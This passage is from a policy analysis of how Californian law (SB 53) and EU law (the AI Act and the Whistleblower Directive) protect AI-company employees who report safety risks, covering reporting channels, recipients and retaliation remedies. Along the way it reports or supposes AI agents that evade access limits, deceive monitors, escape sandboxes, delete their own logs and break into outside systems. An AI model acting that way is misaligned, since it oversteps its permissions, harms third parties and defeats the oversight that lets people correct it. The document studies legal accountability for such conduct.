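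A red-teamer working under contract in the EU would be in a better position, because the Directive covers contractors, but to be protected would still have to report something the developer did wrong. A model deceiving its monitors is not in itself a breach of the AI Act, but the developer could breach the Act by ignoring the problem in a model already on the EU market, because it must assess and reduce systemic risks. If the model had never left the company, the result would be uncertain.

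### One problem seen in Paris and San Francisco

Suppose a large frontier developer has a coding agent that it never intends to release. Engineers in Paris and San Francisco use it every day to write commercial software. One engineer in each office notices that the agent gets around access limits to read restricted files, and both learn that nobody has assessed this risk. Neither engineer has safety duties. In its framework, the company promises to assess whether each widely used internal model can evade oversight.

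The engineer in San Francisco has a clear violation to report, because the company did not do what it promised in its framework. Section 1102.5 protects a report to the Attorney General or OES, even though the model will never be released.

It matters a great deal for the engineer in Paris, because the Directive does not protect reports about a breach of Californian law. The engineer therefore has to argue that the AI Act applies. The facts support this argument fairly well, since staff in the EU use the agent for commercial work, which makes it hard to call the agent pure research. The company's best reply is that the agent serves "purely internal processes" and is not essential to any product. The engineer probably has reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke EU law, but a French court could disagree.

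If the framework contains no such promise, the engineer in San Francisco has no violation to report, and cannot report the danger under section 1107.1 because that section protects only covered employees. The Paris engineer's position hardly changes, because the AI Act's duties do not depend on what the company promised. A single sentence in a company document can therefore determine which engineer is better protected.

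French law also protects whistleblowers more broadly than the Directive requires. It covers good-faith reports of a threat or harm to the public interest, so the engineer in Paris might not need to prove a breach. National laws elsewhere in the EU may be narrower.

Having the better-protected colleague make the report may not protect the other. If the engineer in San Francisco reports a broken promise, the engineer in Paris who supplied the evidence may have no claim as a helper, because the report concerns Californian law. If the engineer in Paris reports instead, the one in San Francisco would struggle to use the Directive.

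### Which facts make a report safe

The most useful fact in California is a specific commitment or deadline that the company has missed. Employees in any job can then report to the authorities without estimating how many people might be hurt. In the EU, it is most useful to know that the model is on the market there or soon will be, because the AI Act's duties then clearly apply. The seriousness of the danger matters less than one might expect. In California, for example, an assistant who reports a cancelled meeting is better protected than an engineer who reports a 1 in 500 chance of a disaster.

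Several unsafe uses fall between the two laws:

- A developer lets an unreleased model do research without human review, and its framework is too vague for this to count as a violation.
- Agents escape during training or testing and do moderate damage that injures nobody.
- An unreleased model deceives its monitors, but nobody can show that this materially increases catastrophic risk.

Such events may be common. California's complaint says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Mission Local reports that agents at Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that SB 53 did not cover those incidents.

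New duties for companies could close some of these gaps. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report theft of a model or loss of control even when no harm results. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of new models while companies train and evaluate them. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and quotes an expert who thought the extra cost could hold back its competitors. If the Legislature added such a rule to SB 53's transparency duties, it would help whistleblowers, because any employee who knew that a test was running without monitoring could report a violation. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

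The table gives the likely result in each case as the two laws stand.

| Case | Californian law | Whistleblower Directive | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI engineer, June 2026 | Doubtful for a report of danger; probably protected for a misleading statement or suspected crime | Not protected | Whether the engineer can identify a violation |
| Skipped safety review | Protected for any employee of a large developer | Protected in the EU if the model is on the market there or about to be; otherwise uncertain | The written promise |
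| 1 in 500 chance of a $2 billion loss | Uncertain for covered employees; not protected for others | Uncertain in the EU; not protected in California | How courts read "material" and "substantial" |
| Contract red-teamer | Not protected | Protected in the EU for a breach involving a released model; otherwise uncertain | The red-teamer's contract |
| Colleague in San Francisco | Protected if the framework promises the assessment; otherwise not | Not protected | The written promise |
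| Colleague in Paris | Not protected | Uncertain, though French law may protect the report anyway | Whether the AI Act applies to internal use |

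## Where a report goes and what happens to it

An employee with something to report has to choose whom to tell. A manager may be able to stop a test the same day, but may also be the person who decided to run it. An official is more independent, but may not understand the problem or have the power to fix it. SB 53 does not require any of the recipients it names to publish an employee's report, so how much outsiders learn also depends on who receives it.

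### Reporting inside the company

Many employees will first raise a problem with a colleague or manager. In the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) whistleblower programme, three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisation, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*. AIWI expects the same at AI companies, because research depends on discussion and safety concerns are often less clear-cut than bribery or accounting fraud. The SEC figure covers only people whose information led to a successful case, so it leaves out employees whose managers fixed the problem and those who gave up.

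People inside the company already understand its systems and can act quickly. Covered employees can also take a report to a colleague with authority to investigate. LawAI considers this an advantage because that colleague may well work on the safety team and be among the best placed to assess the risk.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous channel for covered employees. The California Legislature set out how it must work:

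1. The employee discloses a suspected danger or violation without giving a name.
2. Every month, the company tells the employee how far its investigation has got and what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share does not apply to that person.

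LawAI considers the quarterly sharing the most important of these features because it shows the board what employees are worried about and how well the channel works. A senior manager who dismisses a warning can no longer assume that the board won't hear of it. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in emailed top executives. If they had used a channel like this, and their concern had met its conditions, the directors should have received the warning and the company's response within about three months.

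The exception for accused executives means the company does not have to show them the report, but it does not expressly forbid the company from doing so. It also covers only officers and directors, so a research manager who skipped a safety test could still learn of the complaint. SB 53 does not specify who should run the channel and requires only that the process be "reasonable". LawAI worries that a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might later be the subject of a report.

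The law also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could send an update every month saying that it is still investigating. But the employee does not have to wait, because SB 53 equally protects a covered employee who goes straight to the Attorney General.

An anonymous reporter may not stay anonymous for long. Suppose 60 people at a company can use the channel, and one of them reports that somebody shortened a particular test of an unreleased model. If only five of the 60 worked on that test, the company can narrow the search to those five from the report's content alone. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to work out who reported, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

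Opening the channel to all staff would make it harder to guess who filed a report. It would also fit with other California law, since LawAI concludes that section 1102.5 probably protects any employee who uses the channel to report a violation. But SB 53 requires companies to give access only to covered employees.

### What companies publish about their channels

In July 2025, AIWI checked which of six major AI companies had published their internal whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had, and AIWI says OpenAI acted under public pressure over its restrictive agreements with departing staff. AIWI named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the French company Mistral as lacking a public policy. All six companies said they had internal channels and protected the people who used them. None published figures on how many reports it received or what happened to them.

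AIWI made this count two months before SB 53 became law, and companies may have published policies since, though SB 53 does not require them to. It requires a large developer to have a channel and to tell covered employees about their rights, but the public and prospective employees have no right to see the policy. A company must describe its internal governance in its frontier AI framework and could describe the channel there, but the law does not specifically require this.

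Companies have some reason to leave the anonymous channel out of their frameworks. The duty to run one is in California's Labor Code, whereas SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million applies to its transparency duties, which are in a different code. A company that ignores its channel therefore risks that penalty only if its framework promises one, because it would then also be breaking its framework.

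AIWI wants companies to publish their whistleblowing policies mainly because outsiders and many employees can't otherwise tell whether the reporting channels work. One employee of a frontier AI company told AIWI that they knew little about the company's procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A public policy would let that person read the rules without revealing an interest in them. AIWI adds that these policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets, and that companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs.

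AIWI also says it has good reason to believe that several AI companies' policies violate the EU's Whistleblower Directive. It did not publish its evidence and offered details only in private, so outsiders can't assess the claim.

A published policy would still not show how a company treats the people who use it. AIWI therefore asks for a second level of disclosure, including the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the results of independent audits. This information would be more useful than the policy, but companies have more reason to withhold it. A company that disclosed 30 safety reports might look worse than a competitor whose staff were afraid to make any.

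### California's Attorney General

Under SB 53, the Attorney General is the main recipient of reports made outside the company. The office can investigate, and only it can sue for the law's civil penalties. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that SB 53 does not say whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the US Attorney General. This should matter little in practice. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to report to California's Legislature on the disclosures received, which only makes sense for California's Attorney General, and the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

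Covered employees can use a whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already ran for workers in every industry. By law, the office refers calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. This works well for a complaint about unpaid taxes, for example, but it is less clear where the office should refer a report that an unreleased model has begun to evade its monitoring, since no agency is responsible for supervising such models.

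SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to reply to a whistleblower or to investigate within a certain time. A covered employee who uses the company's own channel is entitled to monthly updates, but one who contacts the state is not.

LawAI also criticises California's external channels for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality. The hotline is a partial exception, because section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. Under SB 53, the Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies without the employee's consent. The office must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but SB 53 does not list the risk to the employee.

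### Danger without a violation

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report danger, but it gives the Attorney General no new power to remove it. The civil penalties apply only to violations, and LawAI concludes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when there is no violation.

The Attorney General could still do several things with such a report. The simplest is to look for a legal violation behind the reported danger, such as a misleading public statement or a broken promise in the company's framework. The office can issue subpoenas (legal demands for information) before it knows whether anyone broke the law. In November 2026 it served one on the chipmaker Nvidia, and according to the California Department of Justice's *Read the California DOJ Weekly Newsletter* (2026), the answers will help the office evaluate whether the company violated California law.

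The office can also rely on laws not written for AI. Its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in rests partly on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. Boone reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. If the court agrees, California will be able to act against unsafe testing without showing that a developer violated SB 53.

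However, that suit follows an attack on a real company. A judge may be much less willing to restrict a developer because an employee predicts that a model could cause a disaster, particularly if the model has never harmed anyone. The nuisance claim is therefore more useful for dangers that have already caused some damage than for the early warnings that SB 53 was supposed to encourage.

Finally, the Attorney General can send the report to someone with other powers, or ask for new powers. Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI advances and better manage their risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). New legislation would come too late for an urgent danger, but an employee's report could help legislators see gaps in the law.

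The investigation of OpenAI shows how fast the office can move and where it runs into obstacles. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The suit followed on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the break-in.

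But the California Attorney General alleges that by then OpenAI had answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

A whistleblower could make a large difference in a dispute like this by telling officials which records exist. Without that knowledge, officials have to ask for broad categories, and the company decides how to interpret the request. If an employee told them that a particular team keeps a list of every time it loses control of an agent, the office could demand that list. The employee would not need to have a copy or be able to judge how dangerous the incidents were.

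### The state's expertise

Officials can use a technical report only if they have staff who understand it. A report that a model deleted some of its own logs might describe a serious attempt to avoid oversight or a harmless programming error, and telling which may require details that only a specialist would ask about.

In February 2026 Bonta said that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through a new AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), which is based on an interview with Bonta, includes no staff numbers or names of recruits, so it is not clear how many engineers or AI researchers the programme employs.

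A bill called SB 69 would have made such a programme compulsory by requiring the Attorney General to set up a dedicated team, hire or train technical and legal staff, and report publicly on its work each year. The Department of Justice expected this to cost $3.8 million in the first financial year and $7 million in the second, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. A committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, a month before SB 53 became law (CalMatters, 2025). In February 2026, Reuters reported that legislators were considering a similar requirement.

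The office has lawyers it can assign to AI cases; the complaint against OpenAI lists eight besides Bonta. It had also gained some experience from earlier AI work, including its oversight of OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 and its investigation of xAI over sexualised images produced by the chatbot Grok. The office sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter within weeks, but anyone with access to Grok could see what it produced. An investigation of internal use starts from evidence that the company controls, so investigators need more technical knowledge just to know what to look for.

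In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice. California's Office of Emergency Services has since recruited at least one specialist, who helped write the study. Two other contributors now work at Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that employers are competing for people with this knowledge.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies disclose evidence about their risks and government bodies verify it. It lists how to sort incident information among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Whistleblowers can supply some of this information, but they do not reduce the need for staff to verify it.

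### The Office of Emergency Services

OES already holds the companies' incident reports and internal-use summaries, which would help officials check an employee's account. But when employees report to OES, California law protects them only if they report a violation, not a danger alone.

Developers and members of the public can submit incident reports to OES confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. An employee could use it, but would have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and that definition excludes most near misses. OES must review reports from companies but "may" review those from the public, so it could legally leave an employee's report unread.

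Even if OES takes a report seriously, it has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to LawAI. It could warn other agencies or refer a suspected violation to the Attorney General.

Dividing the information between two offices can make a report harder to investigate. Suppose an employee tells the Attorney General that the company's latest summary misstates what its safety tests found. OES holds the summary and must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly allows OES to pass incident reports to other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The Attorney General might persuade OES that investigators need to know, or demand the summary from the company, but that demand would alert the company to the investigation. A case like this would require the close cooperation between the two offices that LawAI recommends.

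### Federal authorities

SB 53 does not define "federal authority." The term seems broad enough to include law enforcement and regulatory agencies, though perhaps not members of Congress. Reporting to a federal authority could be useful if the problem involves national security or affects people in many states.

It is hard to find an agency that can act on a safety report. LawAI writes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission could investigate whether a company misled its shareholders, and the FBI could investigate theft of a model's weights, but neither is responsible for deciding whether a company should let an unreleased model do research without supervision. An employee may therefore have to present a safety problem as a different kind of wrongdoing to reach an agency with the power to act.

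### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office opened a whistleblower tool specifically for AI on 24 November 2025. The tool takes reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who the whistleblower is.

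The inbox is useful for complicated technical reports. An anonymous letter may leave out a fact that investigators need, and they have no way to ask for it. Through the inbox, an official could ask whether a model had internet access during a test, and the whistleblower could check.

The AI Office has also committed to deadlines. According to Pingen, it confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it reports on what it has done. The whistleblower can use these dates to decide when to take the report elsewhere.

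AIWI says that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. It considers these rules stronger than those of other EU-level channels, but says it can't verify how they work in practice. AIWI advised the Commission on the policies behind the tool, so it was partly assessing its own work.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much greater than those SB 53 gives California. But they depend on the AI Act applying to the model, which is uncertain if the model is used only inside the company.

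People outside the EU can also use the tool. An engineer in San Francisco who used it instead of reporting to California's Attorney General would give up the legal protection that comes with such a report, but would reach a specialised recipient and have a better chance of staying anonymous. That might make sense for someone whom SB 53 does not protect anyway, such as a contractor. It is riskier for someone whose knowledge is so specific that the company could identify them once the AI Office starts asking questions.

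People without a professional connection to an AI company, such as journalists or customers, have to complain to the AI Office through a separate route, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. The tool requires their identity and contact details, so they cannot complain anonymously.

### Who gets to see the reports

The recipients differ in what they owe the person who reports, but none of them has to tell the public much.

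| Recipient | What the whistleblower hears | Who else may see the report | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's anonymous channel | Monthly updates | Officers and directors, every quarter | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish |
| California's Attorney General | No reply required by SB 53 | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027, and anything that appears in a lawsuit |
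| OES | No reply required by SB 53 | The same bodies, for incident reports | Anonymised yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed |
| A federal authority | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency |
| The EU's AI Office | Replies after 7 and 14 working days, then feedback within three to six months | Identifying details only with the whistleblower's consent | No number of reports on the tool's web page |

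California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, along with companies' incident reports and internal-use summaries, so journalists have no right to obtain them. An employee can still go to the press, but California law does not expressly protect that choice, while EU law sometimes does.

The Legislature justified this by citing the same risks to public safety and incident response that it cited for the companies' own summaries. For example, a good report about how agents escaped from a sandbox would explain the weakness they used, and criminals could try the same method on another company before anyone fixed it. Reports may also reveal how a developer trains its models, which competitors would like to know.

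Secrecy can also protect the whistleblower. If the Attorney General had to release reports on request, a company could ask for them and look for clues about who wrote them. Employees might then leave out the details that make a report useful.

These are good reasons to withhold a report during an investigation, and to keep some details secret for longer, but they do not obviously justify keeping everything from the public indefinitely. SB 53 already lets companies redact sensitive passages from the documents they must publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. California could similarly publish short, edited accounts of closed cases, though it would have to be careful when only a few people could have known the facts.

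Supporters of whistleblower protection have often said its purpose is to inform officials. The Institute for Law & AI argued in its *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) on a draft of California's frontier AI report that protections "facilitate government access to vital information about risks". By that standard, a confidential report can succeed completely. If officials learn of a dangerous experiment and persuade the company to stop it, people are safer even if they never hear about it. But the public then has to trust that officials read the report, understood it and acted on it.

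### What the yearly totals will show

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about covered employees' reports. The annual report goes to the Legislature and the governor. The public should also be able to read it, because the records exemption does not mention it. As of early December 2026, the first annual report had not been produced.

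The totals will leave a lot out because they need only include reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed. A report from an employee without safety duties, such as the assistant who noticed the skipped review, might not appear even if it led to a lawsuit. The totals also don't have to include reports made to federal agencies or through companies' internal channels. The Attorney General must also remove anything that could compromise a whistleblower's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

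Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, this could leave very little to publish. If the office received four reports in a year, even dividing them by type of danger might let a company guess which one came from its own staff, so the office might publish only the total.

Such a number would be hard to interpret. A low total could mean that companies manage their models well, that employees do not know about the hotline, or that they do not trust the government to protect them. An increase might reflect worse behaviour or greater confidence in the system. The total would be more useful if the Attorney General also published how many reports concerned internal use, how many led to an investigation and how long that took. SB 53 neither requires nor forbids publishing these details.

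OES could easily separate internal use from other cases in its annual report on critical safety incidents, because the incident reports it receives already identify internal use. The Attorney General's staff would have to identify it from the content of employees' reports.

So far, the public has learned more from the suit against OpenAI than it is likely to learn from the totals. Besides the more than 80 losses of control OpenAI had admitted to, the complaint described attacks on other organisations, including attacks on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. A lawsuit can make an investigation's findings public even when the original reports stay confidential. But the Attorney General decides whether to sue and what to include, and a company that settles early or quietly corrects a problem may never face a public complaint.

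## Retaliation and the remedies for it

Whistleblower laws let employees challenge a dismissal only after it happens. Their salary ends at once, but a court case can take years. Whether an employee at an AI company accepts that risk depends partly on how much they could lose and how much of it a court could restore.

### What an employee can lose

Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing that engineers at Anthropic earn a median total of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity, meaning shares or similar rights. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years, and people who leave normally forfeit whatever has not vested. An employee who is dismissed can therefore lose several years of equity that the company had already promised.

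Many staff are not US citizens and need an employer to sponsor their visa. A worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Ganz and Koch point out that retaliation claims are difficult to pursue from abroad. They want whistleblowers to receive a temporary right to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe their reports.

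Finding another job may also be hard. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit and expect this to worsen the social consequences of speaking up. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an engineer with a bad reference from one of them has few comparable employers left. LawAI adds that in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in AI, and that SB 53, unlike the EU's Whistleblower Directive, does not protect family members. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, bars employers from punishing an employee for being related to a whistleblower, but only if the whistleblower reported a violation of law.

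Milder retaliation is harder to prove. An employee quoted on AIWI's *AI Companies* page expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." For example, a manager might stop inviting a researcher to meetings or remove their access to an unreleased model. Developers also restrict access for good security reasons, so the researcher would struggle to show that losing it was a punishment.

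Anonymity protects a whistleblower only until the company works out who made the report. According to a collection of cases published by AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and identify which employees had access to the information. The team was looking for leaks to journalists, but the same method could identify someone who made a protected report, if the company learned what was in it.

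### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, it came to light that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements that were unusually harsh because they put vested equity at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. AIWI reports that he put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth.

AIWI also cites a post on the internet forum LessWrong that says the agreements bound more than 500 former employees for life and that only five had been publicly confirmed as released. Neither number is official, and more people may have been released without announcing it.

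When the news site Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, a threat alone can keep people quiet. The company promised not to enforce the clauses and removed them from its standard exit papers.

Whistleblowers then asked the SEC, the US securities regulator, to investigate, as The Information notes. Their complaint, which The Washington Post reported in July 2024, alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to SEC whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the agency in this way. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already changed its exit process.

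OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy, and the copy listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) is dated October 2024.

SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, which means a report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an opinion article by two whistleblower lawyers, describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on confidentiality agreements that keep employees from speaking publicly. A developer could ask departing staff not to criticise it in the press without violating this part of SB 53, as long as the agreement left them free to make protected reports.

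The Information reports that an unnamed company also sent a cease-and-desist letter to AIWI, an outside group that supports whistleblowers, when AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI in April 2024. He had worked on the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He gave his account of what happened in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June.

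Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him for allegedly leaking a planning document on safety and security. He had sent the document to three outside researchers for comment, which he described as normal practice at the time. He said the company told him that the memo was the reason he was dismissed rather than just warned.

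OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. It also disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his description of its security.

No court has decided between these accounts. The dispute shows why the burden of proof matters, since an employer may have both a lawful and an unlawful motive. Under California's rules, a whistleblower in this position would have to show only that the memo contributed to his dismissal, not that the leak was a mere excuse. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him over the planning document alone.

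But the memo would first have to count as a protected report. In 2024 California protected employees who reported violations of law, and weak security is not necessarily illegal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly notes that a company that ignores its own safety policy may create a clear risk without breaking any existing law. Today a memo like Aschenbrenner's could qualify under SB 53 if a covered employee wrote it and reasonably believed that a theft of model weights could lead to a catastrophe, or that the company was ignoring the security measures in its framework. SB 53 would still not protect sending a document to outside researchers.

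### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2024 and was promoted to a leading position within months. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge.

Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, sets out Kim's main allegations. He says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, especially in its chatbot Grok, and that this "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", ranging from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. He says Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor, rejected the safeguards he proposed and abruptly dismissed him in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)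 also reports his claim that he was about to present his safety concerns to the company's leaders.

According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*, Kim's lawyers say that Musk, whom the complaint does not blame, had told Ba to follow the law and set up safety processes, and that Ba ignored him. They also allege that Ba tried to avoid EU-required safety testing for a model called Grok Code 1, and would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse.

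Kim is seeking damages, and LeoDex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination* reports that he also wants to recover the equity he forfeited. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, named him its president the week before he sued.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. News coverage has not gone beyond the filing of the complaint, so Kim's allegations remain untested as far as the public knows.

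The case will do little to clarify SB 53. Kim lost his job about two weeks before Governor Newsom signed the law and more than three months before it took effect, so he has to rely on older rules. Section 1102.5 requires him to have had reasonable cause to believe that he was reporting a violation of law, and xAI could argue that he only predicted violations. The allegation about EU testing is more specific, but section 1102.5 does not cover EU law.

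SB 53 would protect some of the same complaints if a covered employee made them today. A warning that Grok could give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction might count as a report of danger from a catastrophic risk. A warning that it might encourage discrimination would still be protected only if it concerned a violation of some other law.

### Bringing a claim in California

A retaliation case under SB 53 has several steps, which the California Legislature largely copied from the rules for other whistleblowers.

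1. The employee shows that they made a protected report and that the developer then punished them.
2. The employee shows that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. It need not be the only reason or even the main one, and the employee only has to show that this is more likely than not.
3. The developer then has to prove that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. It must do so by "clear and convincing evidence", which is a higher standard than the employee's but lower than the one for criminal convictions.
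4. If the employee wins, the court can order the developer to pay their legal fees in addition to other remedies.

Suppose an evaluator tells the Attorney General that a developer skipped a safety test, and loses their job six weeks later in a round of layoffs. If the developer has a list of planned layoffs from before the report with the evaluator's name on it, the developer will probably win. If a manager added the name the week after learning of the report, the developer will find it very hard to meet the higher standard.

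The timing alone could also help the evaluator. Under another California law, SB 497, courts presume retaliation, unless the employer rebuts it, when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, including reports of legal violations under section 1102.5. SB 53 has no such presumption, so an employee who reported a danger but no violation may not benefit from SB 497's.

The employee can ask a court for an injunction before the case ends, such as an order that the developer temporarily give them their job back. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. In deciding whether temporary relief is justified, it must consider whether punishing the employee would deter other covered employees from reporting. The order stays in force if the developer appeals, but the developer may still discipline the employee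 for something unrelated.

This could be the most valuable remedy for someone on a work visa. Damages paid two years later won't help an engineer who had to leave the country after 60 days. But the engineer would have to find a lawyer and persuade a court within those 60 days.

Lawyers disagree about how much money SB 53 lets an employee recover. The two whistleblower lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government object that it does not explicitly authorise compensation for lost income or emotional distress, as other California whistleblower laws do. LawAI says that covered employees can use the existing remedies in the state's Labor Code, including damages. SB 53 provides that its remedies add to those under other state laws, which supports LawAI's view. The disagreement matters most for people who report only a danger, because those who report a violation can also sue under section 1102.5.

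Lost equity raises a similar problem. Ganz and Koch think whistleblowers can probably recover it under existing court decisions, but they want legislators to say so explicitly. Even then, a court would have to value shares that the employee might have sold at any time over several years, in a company whose value can change enormously during the case.

A contract may also keep the dispute out of court, since many American employers require staff to settle disputes through arbitration, a private process with no jury and usually no public record. SB 53 doesn't ban such clauses. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let eight former SpaceX employees bring their claims in court despite their arbitration agreements, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. They say SpaceX fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged social media posts.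 *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX's arbitration clauses* (Holland, 2026) explains that the 2–1 ruling depends on the sexual harassment claims in the case, so it would not help an engineer who had complained only about AI safety.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close this gap. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, the Act would make arbitration and secrecy clauses unenforceable where they prohibit protected disclosures. Whistleblowers would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would be entitled to their job back, lost pay, damages and legal fees.

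### Bringing a claim in the EU

Under the Whistleblower Directive, if an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes that the report caused the harm. The employer then has to prove that it acted for properly justified reasons.

The Directive's list of forbidden retaliation also suits a small industry. Besides dismissal, demotion and lost pay, it includes negative references, damage to someone's reputation and blacklisting, where employers in an industry agree not to hire someone. An engineer whose reputation was damaged could therefore have a claim even if they kept their job. It would still be difficult to prove that several companies had informally agreed to avoid someone.

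Koivula and Koch list reinstatement and full back pay among the remedies, with additional damages in some countries. Member states must also make temporary relief available while a case is under way. Some states offer practical help as well. Belgium's Federal Institute for Human Rights, for example, gives whistleblowers psychological support, legal assistance and money towards their legal costs.

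Secrecy clauses do not bind people who make a protected report, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that they needed to disclose the information to reveal the breach. This condition limits what they can disclose. An engineer reporting a missing risk assessment may need to describe the model and its access to company systems, but probably does not need to hand over its training code. Employees also cannot sign away their rights under the Directive, including by agreeing to go to arbitration.

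The Directive leaves penalties to the member states, which must make them "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Member states must penalise employers who retaliate, obstruct a report, bring abusive lawsuits against whistleblowers or reveal a whistleblower's identity. They must also penalise people who knowingly report false information. The amounts vary by country, so the same developer may face quite different deterrents in Dublin and Paris.

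| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| What the whistleblower must show | The report contributed to the punishment | They made a report and then suffered harm |
| What the employer must prove | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway | That it had properly justified reasons |
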